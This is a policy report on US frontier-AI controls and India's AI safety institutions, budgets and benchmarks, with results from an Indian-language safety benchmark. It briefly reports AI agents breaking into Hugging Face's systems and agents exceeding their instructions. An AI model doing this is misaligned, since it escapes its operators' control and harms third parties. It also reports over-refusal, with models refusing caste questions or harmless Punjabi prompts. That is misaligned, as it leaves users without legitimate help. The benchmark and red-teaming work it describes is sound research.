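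"Licensing" fairly describes how the US government has treated the newest closed models from American companies. The term does not fit open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because the framework leaves them out. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) thinks the framework was never the right tool for the Chinese models. Export controls would not easily fill that gap because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

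The administration still describes its approach as self-regulation. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the pledge "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Companies therefore face few written federal duties and a real possibility that officials will stop a release anyway. That possibility is hard for developers to prepare for, and it leaves foreign governments unable to predict which models they will be able to use.

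### Bills before Congress

None of the main US federal proposals is law. In July, Transformer described a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Three later proposals are stronger, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let officials block a dangerous model without first setting binding federal safety standards.

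The companies disagree about what Congress should do. OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws, which Congress would then replace with a single national standard based on them. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block risky models, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal version is at least as strong. Google wants an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, so for any of these proposals to become law, he would have to change his mind or Congress would have to override his veto.

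### Consumer and liability law

Consumer protection agencies can investigate a developer without an AI-specific law. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It can act against unfair and deceptive practices, such as misleading customers about safety, but it has no general power to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

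Courts apply liability law, usually after someone has suffered harm. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco because its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs allege that this violated California's computer fraud law, and argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the agents acted autonomously. If they won, developers everywhere would have a reason to control their agents more tightly. Duball also reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus.

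People outside the US may struggle even to get a case heard. When the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in Delhi in 2024, OpenAI argued that Indian courts had no jurisdiction because it had no office or servers in the country. OpenAI has since registered a company in India, which should make that argument harder to repeat.

### Market entry and public procurement

Any government that can block a website can set conditions for serving its citizens. Italy's data protection authority did this in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. Indonesia used the power similarly when it blocked Grok in January 2026. In both cases officials objected to something they could see in a product already released, and neither government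 obtained a role in testing the next model.

Governments can also influence developers as customers. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security requires AI systems adopted by US agencies to be reliable and controllable. But government buyers can also press a company to loosen its safeguards. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tried to keep limits on the military's use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which led to litigation in the federal courts. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work soon afterwards. Few other governments buy enough AI from a frontier developer to apply that much pressure.

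### Countries that only buy access

The June withdrawal did limited practical damage. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, the controls lasted 18 days, and older Anthropic models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. Companies whose software automatically switches to the newest model were the most exposed. A firm in Bengaluru with such a system could have lost part of its service overnight without ever having seen the letter that caused it. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the US, so it applied to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa in California as well as to one in India.

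In India the episode added to an existing debate about reliance on a few suppliers. The Reserve Bank of India had identified AI as a new operational risk in its *Financial Stability Report*. In the Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), Lalitagauri Kulkarni argues that the concentration of advanced cyber capabilities in one company makes this risk more serious. Kulkarni is concerned about institutions such as those that run India's mobile payments, telephone networks and hospitals, and concludes that India must learn to assess frontier models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions.

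That would help India judge whether attackers could use a new model against its payment system, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running. To protect itself against a sudden withdrawal, an Indian bank needs contracts with several suppliers, older or open-weight models in reserve, and staff who have practised switching between them. These measures cost money, and the substitute model may be worse, but the bank can take them without US permission or a new Indian law.

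### Whether a large market gives India leverage

India has no frontier AI developer, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT each week. A company that hopes to sell to those users for decades has reason to listen to their government.

India has used such leverage before. In 2021 its central bank barred Mastercard from taking on new domestic customers because the company had not stored payment data in India, and lifted the ban about a year later when the company complied. After the government objected in January 2026 to sexualised images made with Grok, X blocked thousands of items, deleted accounts and promised to follow Indian law.

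In March 2024 India's technology ministry advised companies to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors protested, and within two weeks the ministry had dropped the requirement. No AI statute backed the advice, and the ministry had no laboratory that could have tested the models. The India AI guidelines it has issued since are voluntary.

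India also has less bargaining power than its number of users would suggest. OpenAI offered Indians a year of its cheapest paid plan for free from late 2025, which means many of those users bring in little money now. Blocking ChatGPT would also hurt Indian students and software companies immediately, whereas Mastercard's customers could turn to Visa or to RuPay, India's own card network. Open-weight models make a threat to block ChatGPT somewhat more credible, because they would give users an alternative, though usually a less capable one.

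India's market can therefore help the government change how a product behaves in India, but it cannot guarantee that companies will supply the product. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access in June. India could try for a middle option, such as testing models before companies sell them to Indians. To make that a condition of sale, it would need the legal authority to require testing and evaluators who can carry it out.

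## India's government institutions for AI safety

India's government has promised new rules on AI and an institute to test AI models. It announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, and on 8 October 2026 it promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. By 6 December it had not published the paper and had apparently not formally set up the institute. For now India relies on 13 research projects, voluntary guidelines, and agencies with powers over particular uses of AI.

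### The status of the IndiaAI Safety Institute

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme, which the cabinet approved in March 2024. That December the government told the upper house of Parliament that it had consulted companies, universities, civil society groups and international bodies on how the institute should work (Rajya Sabha, 2024). According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the Mission would incubate the institute, and universities and private companies would join it and take on projects.

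Officials have since described the institute's status in conflicting ways. In May 2025, when inviting organisations to become partners, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established". In evidence printed in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the IT ministry listed the institute among the Mission's first-year achievements, but elsewhere described it as still "being established". Ease My Prep, a site for exam candidates, summarises a July 2026 government release announcing that the institute had been set up.

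The latest and most specific statement came from Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary in the IT ministry. On 7 October 2026 he told a conference in New Delhi that the Mission had 13 safety projects in place. It intended to add more once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

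These statements are compatible if "established" refers to a programme run by the Mission's own staff and "constituted" to an organisation with its own legal basis, head and budget. India has such a programme. The contact address in the 2025 call for partners belonged to a fellow at the ministry, which suggests the institute had few staff of its own then.

### How the hub-and-spoke model would work

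The IndiaAI Safety Institute follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office assigns tasks to partner organisations. Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to carry out its tasks, which the office can change as needs change. Universities, research bodies, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could apply to become partners, and IndiaAI extended the application deadline by a month, to 9 July 2025.

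The institute has four tasks:

- research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement methods
- India-specific guidelines and frameworks
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

Only the last of these clearly concerns frontier models. The ministry gave the parliamentary committee a similar account. It named bias, misuse and misinformation as the main risks, and said that governments still lacked accepted standards and evaluation systems for AI.

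The hub-and-cell model suits a country whose experts mostly work in universities. A cell lets a professor in Jodhpur or Kharagpur contribute without moving to Delhi, whereas a new central laboratory would have to recruit such people away from their universities. But Japan's similar design has suffered from having too few central staff. India's hub would also need people who can decide what to test, combine the cells' results and explain them to ministers.

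A network of cells is also a poor way to handle unreleased models. A frontier developer that lends a government a model with its safeguards removed will want to know who can use it and where. The government can give that assurance more easily with one secure office than with a dozen campuses. The eligibility rules also let companies become partners, and some of them may sell the kinds of systems the institute should examine. The hub would need rules to keep companies from testing their own products or those of rivals.

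### The 13 projects

The Mission selected eight projects from more than 2,000 responses to its first call. Its second call opened in December 2024 and attracted more than 400 proposals, of which a technical committee picked five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. India therefore has many more organisations willing to do this work than the Mission has funded.

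Eight of the 13 projects and the organisations that run them are:

| Project | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| Making generative models "unlearn" specific information | Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur |
| Synthetic data to reduce bias in training data | IIT Roorkee |
| Reducing bias in healthcare systems | National Institute of Technology, Raipur |
| ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
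| Machine learning that protects privacy | IIT Delhi |
| Explainable AI for security | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology |
| Saakshya, a system for detecting deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras |
| Detecting faked voices in real time | IIT Kharagpur |

Two more first-round projects cover ethical frameworks and governance testing. According to LatestLY, the remaining second-round projects deal with forged recordings and signatures, gender bias in language models for agriculture, and tools for penetration testing language models. In penetration testing, specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do.

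Little evidence of results is public so far. When the parliamentary committee asked about progress on four of the first-round projects, the ministry mostly replied with a list of the winners. It named one result, an early method from IIT Roorkee that balances training data before a model learns from it. If a bank's records contain many loans to men and few to women, a model trained on them may learn to treat being male as a sign of a good borrower. The method adjusts the data so that combinations of outcomes and sensitive attributes, such as sex, are more balanced. This is useful to an Indian lender but does not help assess what a frontier model can do.

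Most of the projects concern AI safety in the broad sense. At least three of the five second-round projects deal with deepfakes or other forgeries, which are already a serious problem in India. The penetration-testing tools come closest to the UK AISI's work, because testers could use them to probe a foreign model's safeguards. Unlearning could also matter for frontier risks if it can remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. None of the project descriptions mentions loss of control or tests of whether a model can help someone make weapons.

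The ministry planned to develop 25 Indian tools and frameworks for governing AI under this part of the Mission. If each project produces one tool, the 13 projects would deliver about half.

### The IndiaAI Mission's budget

The government allotted the Mission ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, a little over $1 billion. (A crore is ten million.) The ministry gave the parliamentary committee this breakdown:

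| Part of the Mission | Five-year allocation (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, including Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

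The Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which funds the 13 projects and includes the institute, receives ₹20.46 crore (a little over $2 million) over five years. The Mission has set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies. AISI receives about 40 times the pillar's five-year allocation in a single year, and even CAISI's annual appropriation is more than four times as large as that allocation.

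Spread evenly, the allocation comes to about ₹4.1 crore a year. That would pay roughly three AISI specialists at the middle of its London pay range, though it would pay for more staff in Delhi, where salaries are lower. If the 13 projects took the whole allocation, they would receive less than ₹1.6 crore each on average, with nothing left for the hub. The seven-pillar breakdown has no separate line for the institute. The government could move money from another pillar, so the figure is a better guide to the government's original priorities than to the most it could spend.

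Spending on the Mission has been far below the plan. Takshashila, a think tank in Bengaluru, reports that the Mission spent ₹19.24 crore in the 2024–25 financial year. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, then cut its estimate to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Using the reduced estimate for 2025–26, these three years add up to ₹1,819 crore, about 18% of the Mission's five-year total. To spend the rest on time, the Mission would have to spend almost ₹4,300 crore in each of the last two years.

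Even 18% may prove too high, because the 2026–27 figure is a budget that the government could revise downwards again. If the government cut it by the same proportion as the previous year's, the three-year total would be about 12%.

Most of the money has gone to computing. Takshashila found that the Mission had disbursed more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies, over 85% of it for Indian generative models from developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen. This total exceeds the roughly ₹819 crore that the budget papers show for the first two years, so some of the subsidy had probably been committed but not yet paid.

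Lack of money does not explain the small safety allocation. The government cut ₹1,200 crore from the 2025–26 estimate, almost 59 times the safety pillar's allocation for all five years. Companies supply the Mission with processors at an average price of about ₹115 an hour each, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). At that price, the whole safety allocation would rent about 200 of the more than 38,000 processors the Mission has secured for a year. The institute could run substantial tests if the Mission reserved a small share of this capacity for it.

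### Who makes decisions about AI

| Body | Role in AI policy | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) | Writes policy and runs the Mission | Makes rules under the Information Technology Act |
| AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) | Coordinates ministries and regulators | Works through its members |
| CERT-In | Responds to cyber incidents | Can require incident reports |
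| Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India | Supervise AI in their own industries | Can give orders to the firms they regulate |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Research, guidelines and training | None |

MeitY, the IT ministry, has the most influence. It writes the rules for online services, controls the IndiaAI Mission's budget and speaks for the government on AI. It also promotes the industry, so the same officials decide how strictly to regulate AI and try to spread its use.

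AIGEG, which MeitY formed in early 2026, brings other ministries and the sector regulators into these decisions. A separate Technology and Policy Expert Committee, with members from industry and the IITs, advises it. Officials expected AIGEG to push for one legal framework covering every company that offers AI in India, including developers of language models (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). They also expected it to steer most funding towards a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months. Safety testing would compete poorly under such a target, because its benefit is often only that it prevents harm, which is hard to measure.

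India already had several committees to coordinate AI policy. The ministry told the parliamentary committee about an advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, whose sub-committee on governance began work in November 2023. An inter-ministerial committee followed in April 2024 to review the law, issue joint guidance and agree on a common list of risks. Its remit looks very similar to AIGEG's. In June 2025 the government asked the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair another committee, to find overlaps between ministries' AI projects. None of these bodies meets the need for a permanent technical staff that all of them could consult.

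CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, has more practical experience. Its 2022 directions require companies to report many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. It has published advisories on AI language models and deepfakes, and guidelines on documenting what goes into an AI system. In October 2024 it ran an exercise on AI-enabled attacks with Southeast Asian countries, and it has created a certificate in AI security with the company SISA. These activities mainly prepare organisations to defend themselves. But a team that investigates cyberattacks knows what an attacker needs, so CERT-In would be a sensible place to begin testing models' cyber abilities.

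The sector regulators can give orders to companies that use AI, but usually not to those that develop it. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank set up a committee on responsible AI in finance. The Reserve Bank could order an Indian bank to test a chatbot before letting it advise borrowers, but could not order Anthropic to give access to the underlying model. In telecommunications, government engineers have written a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. The telecoms regulator has proposed a national Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, with itself as the parent body.

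The government is also training officials in AI. When the ministry gave evidence to the committee, it counted 2,994 officials who had taken AI courses through its main retraining programme, and it had started a course at IIT Delhi on using AI responsibly in government. Such courses help a district officer buy a chatbot sensibly, but judging a developer's claim that its model cannot help build a weapon requires much more specialised training.

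### The November 2025 guidelines and existing law

MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, after two rounds of drafting. The sub-committee had released its recommendations for public comment in January. In July the ministry appointed a new committee to draw on existing laws and review developments abroad, according to the Press Information Bureau. The final guidelines recommended two of the bodies described above, a coordinating group and an expert committee to advise it.

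The guidelines set out principles such as accountability, safety and inclusion, and rely on existing laws and regulators instead of a new AI law, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). The ministry reasons that most harms from AI are already illegal, including fraud by callers using synthetic voices. The Information Technology Act of 2000 does not distinguish between computers that use AI and those that do not. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows fines of up to ₹250 crore for mishandling personal data, though it was not yet in force when the ministry gave evidence on it.

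The government can also update rules under an existing law without a new act of Parliament. In February 2026, it amended the rules for online platforms to define and regulate AI-generated content, according to the Press Information Bureau. This approach suits deepfakes because they are videos or recordings that someone can find, label or remove.

Existing Indian law is much less suited to dangerous abilities in frontier models. No Indian law requires developers to test whether a model can break into a power company's network, to give officials the results or to delay a release. A duty to test would apply before an attack, whereas existing law would apply after one, when the police would have to find a suspect who might be abroad.

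The ministry has also been reluctant to restrict foreign models. When the parliamentary committee asked whether India should limit services such as ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, the ministry replied that Indian researchers needed access to various AI platforms and that restrictions could hold them back. It preferred data-protection safeguards that apply to every company. This gives Indian users and start-ups more choice, but weakens any threat to make foreign models' market access depend on testing.

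### The delayed regulation paper

During 2026, the government moved away from the view that existing law was enough. In July, S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised but that India might now need a dedicated law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). In September, Vaishnaw called regulation necessary to protect users.

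On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for regulations. He called safety "the most important point", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), and spoke at length about deepfakes. The paper would also cover retraining workers and making sure AI's benefits reach everyone. He wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which means building rules into technology as well as law. For example, a rule could require video generators to mark their output automatically, so that platforms don't have to rely on users to disclose that a clip is fake.

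Vaishnaw expected industry to mostly regulate itself, but he also announced that only companies on an approved government list would be able to bid for AI projects from central and state departments. India could use such a list to require safety tests without a new AI law. The tests would apply to companies that want government contracts, but not to the consumer services that most Indians use.

Two weeks later, on 23 October, the minister went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that consultation would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The 30 days ended on 7 November, and the ministry had not published the consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the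 delay to changes in advanced models in the meantime.

The report appeared amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement cannot explain why the ministry missed its deadline, which had passed four weeks earlier, though a government would have good reason to check whether its draft covered such a discovery. Frontier models improve every few months, so a ministry that waits for them to stop changing may never publish. It could avoid this by consulting on powers that do not depend on any one model, such as the power to require incident reports or access for evaluators.

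### The argument over a funded institute

Supporters of a funded institute think India will lose influence as well as protection if it delays. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article published on 1 October, warned that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for developing countries and India will inherit their decisions. Lalitagauri Kulkarni's August column in Business Standard argued for an institute on grounds of protection.

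Some go further and want a regulator. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that India needs an independent body that can require tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. He argued that tests should reflect Indian conditions, including regional accents, caste, religion and gender. His company could gain business from compulsory testing, but results from Singapore's multilingual exercise support his point about language.

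In September 2026, after warnings from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted calls to pause AI development, ministry sources told the Press Trust of India that India had no reason to pause its research because it was not at the frontier. The country's aim was to build applications and models that work for its people, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The sources added that companies already had to report incidents involving AI agents that exceed their instructions, and that the government was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for those reports.

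*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the government's Economic Survey of January 2026, makes the economic case for this strategy. It argues that India has limited capital, computing capacity and energy, so building smaller systems for particular sectors would be a better use of scarce money than copying rich countries' race for scale. On this view, public spending on frontier risks would address a technology that India does not produce, instead of providing tools that farmers and clinics could use now.

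This is a good argument against pausing Indian research or trying to build an Indian rival to GPT-6 Astra, but a much weaker one against an institute. Indians use frontier models whether or not India builds them, and a criminal anywhere can use one against an Indian bank. The ministry can also pay for both, since the safety pillar receives only 0.2% of the Mission's allocation. Some officials seem to agree that more is needed. Sixteen days after the ministry sources spoke, Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails.

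Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, takes a position between the two sides. He told Business Standard that a blanket AI law would burden start-ups that build on foreign models. He thinks rules for the models themselves should stay voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains one at frontier scale or a system causes widespread harm in India, but that rules for using AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services should be binding now. Although he disagrees with Padmanabhuni about the law, he agrees that independent testing is India's most urgent need.

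Industry experts were similarly split after American companies signed the White House's voluntary safety pledge in September. They agreed that India should design a framework for its own languages, scale and applications (Deccan Chronicle, *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact*, 2026). They disagreed on whether voluntary commitments would be enough, and some wanted a mix of voluntary and binding measures (Rediff, *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework*, 2026).

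The size of the institute India needs depends partly on how much it can learn from other countries' tests. If AISI finds that a model can break into a corporate network in Britain, the result probably holds for a similar network in Mumbai, so India would gain little from repeating the whole test if AISI publishes it and Indian officials can interpret it. AISI is much less likely to test models for caste bias or to test their safeguards in Telugu. A modest Indian institute could therefore begin with Indian languages and uses, and keep a few specialists in cyber and biological risks to follow foreign work. It would need to do more frontier testing itself if other governments stopped sharing results, as CAISI largely did after June 2026.

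### Carnegie India's 2024 proposal

Before the government announced the institute, Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, argued in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that India should not copy the British or American design. He wrote that supporters thought an Indian institute could supply testing skills the government lacked, give other developing countries a model and keep rich countries from dominating the rules. Sceptics in industry and government feared it would add bureaucracy to a field already crowded with ministries, and suspected that India was considering an institute only because the West wanted one.

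Chaudhuri proposed that the institute leave regulation to the ministries. A leading technology university or a centre for social-impact projects could host it, with links to other groups around the country. It would offer laboratories and cheap computing for work in areas such as agriculture, water and health. Engineers from Kenya and Nauru could work there with colleagues from Germany and the US, and adapt open models using data from India and similar countries.

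The government adopted much of the proposed structure. Its institute has no regulatory powers, relies on universities and concentrates on Indian conditions. The government has made less progress on international cooperation. The 2025 call for partners was aimed at Indian institutions and organisations registered under Indian law, and India remains outside the International Network. The Mission provides cheap computing, but most of the subsidy has gone to Indian companies and groups building generative models.

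The sceptics' fear of a powerful new bureaucracy has not come true, since the institute has not yet been formally constituted. Chaudhuri's separation between testing and regulation may be harder to keep if India passes an AI law. If the law required companies to test their AI systems, officials would need someone to check the results, and the institute would be the obvious choice. Companies might then share less with it than they would with a research body that cannot affect their sales. The government could reduce that problem by letting the institute report its findings and leaving decisions on penalties to MeitY or a sector regulator.

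## Indian universities, think tanks and training groups

Outside government, India's AI safety policy work takes place in a few university centres and think tanks, and in small, mostly volunteer-run training groups. Most of them treat safety as one subject among several, and headcounts are hard to find.

| Organisation | Staff | Known backers | Main subject | Work that reached policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
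| Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), IIT Madras | About 20 people listed, roles not given | Google and Ericsson are members | Responsible AI, governance | Its head chaired the committee that drafted the national guidelines |
| Carnegie India, New Delhi | Unclear | Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank | Technology and foreign policy | Its 2024 proposal resembles the government's safety institute |
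| Centre for Communication Governance, National Law University Delhi | Unclear | Works with the Global Network Initiative | Technology law and rights | Events around the 2026 summit; effect unclear |
| Takshashila Institution, Bengaluru | Unclear | Unclear | Public policy | Analysis of the IndiaAI Mission's spending; effect unclear |
| AI4Bharat, IIT Madras | Unclear | EkStep Foundation, Nilekani Philanthropies | Indian-language AI | Tests meant partly for government buyers; effect unclear |

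### The Centre for Responsible AI

CeRAI has the clearest record of influence. IIT Madras set it up in 2023 with Google as a member (The Times of India, *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member*, 2023). That September the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson joined as a "platinum" member for five years, which included joint research (Ericsson, 2023). Both companies sell or use AI systems, so the centre has some of the same reasons to avoid offending industry that a government institute has when it depends on voluntary model access.

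DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI's role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit* describes CeRAI as a "virtual" centre within the university's school of data science and AI. CeRAI's website lists roughly 20 people, who may therefore include professors and students with other duties. Much of their work concerns AI already in use. For example, one of the eight reports and initiatives in CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* examines how apps and human managers jointly direct delivery riders and drivers.

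The centre's influence comes largely through its head, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran. He chaired the committee that drafted the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). He also chaired the 2026 summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. According to IIT Madras, the group aimed to recommend governance guidelines and widen access to safety resources. It produced a governance guidance note and the Trusted AI Commons, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Ravindran has since joined a UN scientific panel. His roles give the university unusually good access to policy, but much of that access depends on him.

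### Think tanks and legal researchers

Carnegie India's best claim to influence on AI safety is Rudra Chaudhuri's 2024 proposal, which resembles the government's institute, though this does not prove that officials took the design from him. Carnegie's other work on Indian AI is often about competitiveness. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argued that India should add a competitiveness strategy to its "AI for All" approach and fill gaps in research talent, Indian data and advanced research.

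The Centre for Communication Governance brings legal expertise that engineering schools usually lack. It has mapped the objectives and governance structures of existing AI safety institutes, which could help officials still deciding how India's should work. In 2025 the Centre and the Global Network Initiative, an international group of technology companies and civil society organisations, started a project to give academics and activists more influence at the 2026 summit. For that project they commissioned *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026), which summarises the main debates for participants. Sengupta reports concerns that the International Network's shared tests may not reflect differences in language, culture and income, even though Kenya is a member.

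Takshashila's work is closer to auditing. It analysed budget papers and computing subsidies and showed how far the IndiaAI Mission's spending had fallen behind the plan. Members of Parliament could use these figures to question the IT ministry without knowing how to test a model.

Other think tanks treat AI as part of foreign and security policy. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) held its own events before the summit. NatStrat, convened by former ambassador Pankaj Saran, argues that India can demand responsible behaviour from the leading AI countries and companies because it supplies many of their customers and much of their talent and data. NatStrat wants rules that protect India against misuse of AI, but someone in India would have to judge whether developers were following them.

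### Vatsa's claim about safety benchmarks

On 7 October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, an AI professor at IIT Jodhpur, told a conference in New Delhi that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, which lets testers compare models. Business Standard reports that Vatsa also said models do not use benchmarks developed independently in India. IIT Jodhpur runs or shares two of the government's 13 safety projects.

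India has produced at least one AI safety benchmark, if tests for social bias count. AI4Bharat, a language-technology group at IIT Madras, published INDIC-BIAS in June 2025. It contains more than 20,000 manually checked scenarios about caste, religion, region and tribe. *FairI Tales* (2025) reports negative bias against marginalised groups on all three of the benchmark's tasks, in tests of 14 popular models.

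Another bias test, *BharatBBQ* (2025), has more than 49,000 examples in each of eight languages: English, Hindi, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Bengali, Odia and Assamese. Some questions can't be answered from the information given. For example, if a story mentions two people from different castes and asks which one is a thief, the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that picks one may be relying on a stereotype. Five families of open models showed significantly more bias in the Indian languages than in English.

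Bias tests can be hard to score when a model avoids the subject. *IndiCASA* (2025) measures bias about caste, religion, gender, disability and class. During that work, Google's Gemma models often refused to answer prompts that mentioned caste or religion. A refusal avoids repeating a stereotype, but it could also leave a student without an ordinary explanation of caste discrimination.

Indian groups also test AI systems for more than bias. In August 2026, AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a testing platform. It covers areas including safety, speech and Indian legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a method for testing health chatbots in which Indian civil society groups and users help decide what to test and how to score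 the answers.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026) contains six tests built on AISI's Inspect software. One covers India's digital public services, where a model should explain how to enrol in Aadhaar, the national identity system, but refuse to help someone fool its identity checks. Others test whether models refuse harmful requests in Indian languages and whether they give in when a user keeps pressing over three turns.

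*Inspect India Evals* lists India's IT ministry as its institution, but it is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the tests. The results are very preliminary. In most of the tests, each of five open models answered only five questions, so one more correct answer could raise a score by 20 percentage points. The abstract gives two models 80% each on a combined index, while the results give them 83.1% and 76.6%. The paper is therefore better evidence that Indian testers can reuse British software than that one model is safer than another.

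Vatsa's claim is much stronger if "AI safety" is used in its narrow sense. None of these tests measures whether a model can break into a computer network, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control.

There is also some support for Vatsa's second claim. OpenAI worked with outside experts to build its own benchmark, IndQA, to measure how well models understand Indian culture. It has questions in 12 languages and ten areas of knowledge (OpenAI, *Introducing IndQA*, 2025). But IndQA does not test safety, and one example cannot establish that no developer uses Indian benchmarks.

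### What IndicSafe tests and what it found

The most detailed results on harmful requests in Indian languages come from researchers in the US. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Both work for the American software company Oracle, so the benchmark does not come from an Indian institution.

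A team wrote 500 prompts in English, drawing on Indian social media, news and messaging-app rumours. Their subjects include caste and gender discrimination, religious hatred, political manipulation, instructions for violence and false health claims, such as garlic as a cure for cancer. Another 125 prompts are harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala, to check whether a model refuses too often.

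Native speakers translated the prompts for intent rather than word for word. Reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced 28. Each model answered all 6,000 translated prompts, producing 60,000 answers. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual reviewers also labelled 3,000 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o fairly well, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

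Half of all answers were safe and 18.7% were unsafe, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 84% | 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 79% | 5% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 3% | 27% | 10% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 59% | 21% | 16% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 46% | 35% | 6% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 5% | 50% | 16% | 30% |

Results also varied by language, with safe answers more common in Hindi and Marathi, and refusals and ambiguous answers more common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, so it would often be useless as well as unsafe for Punjabi speakers.

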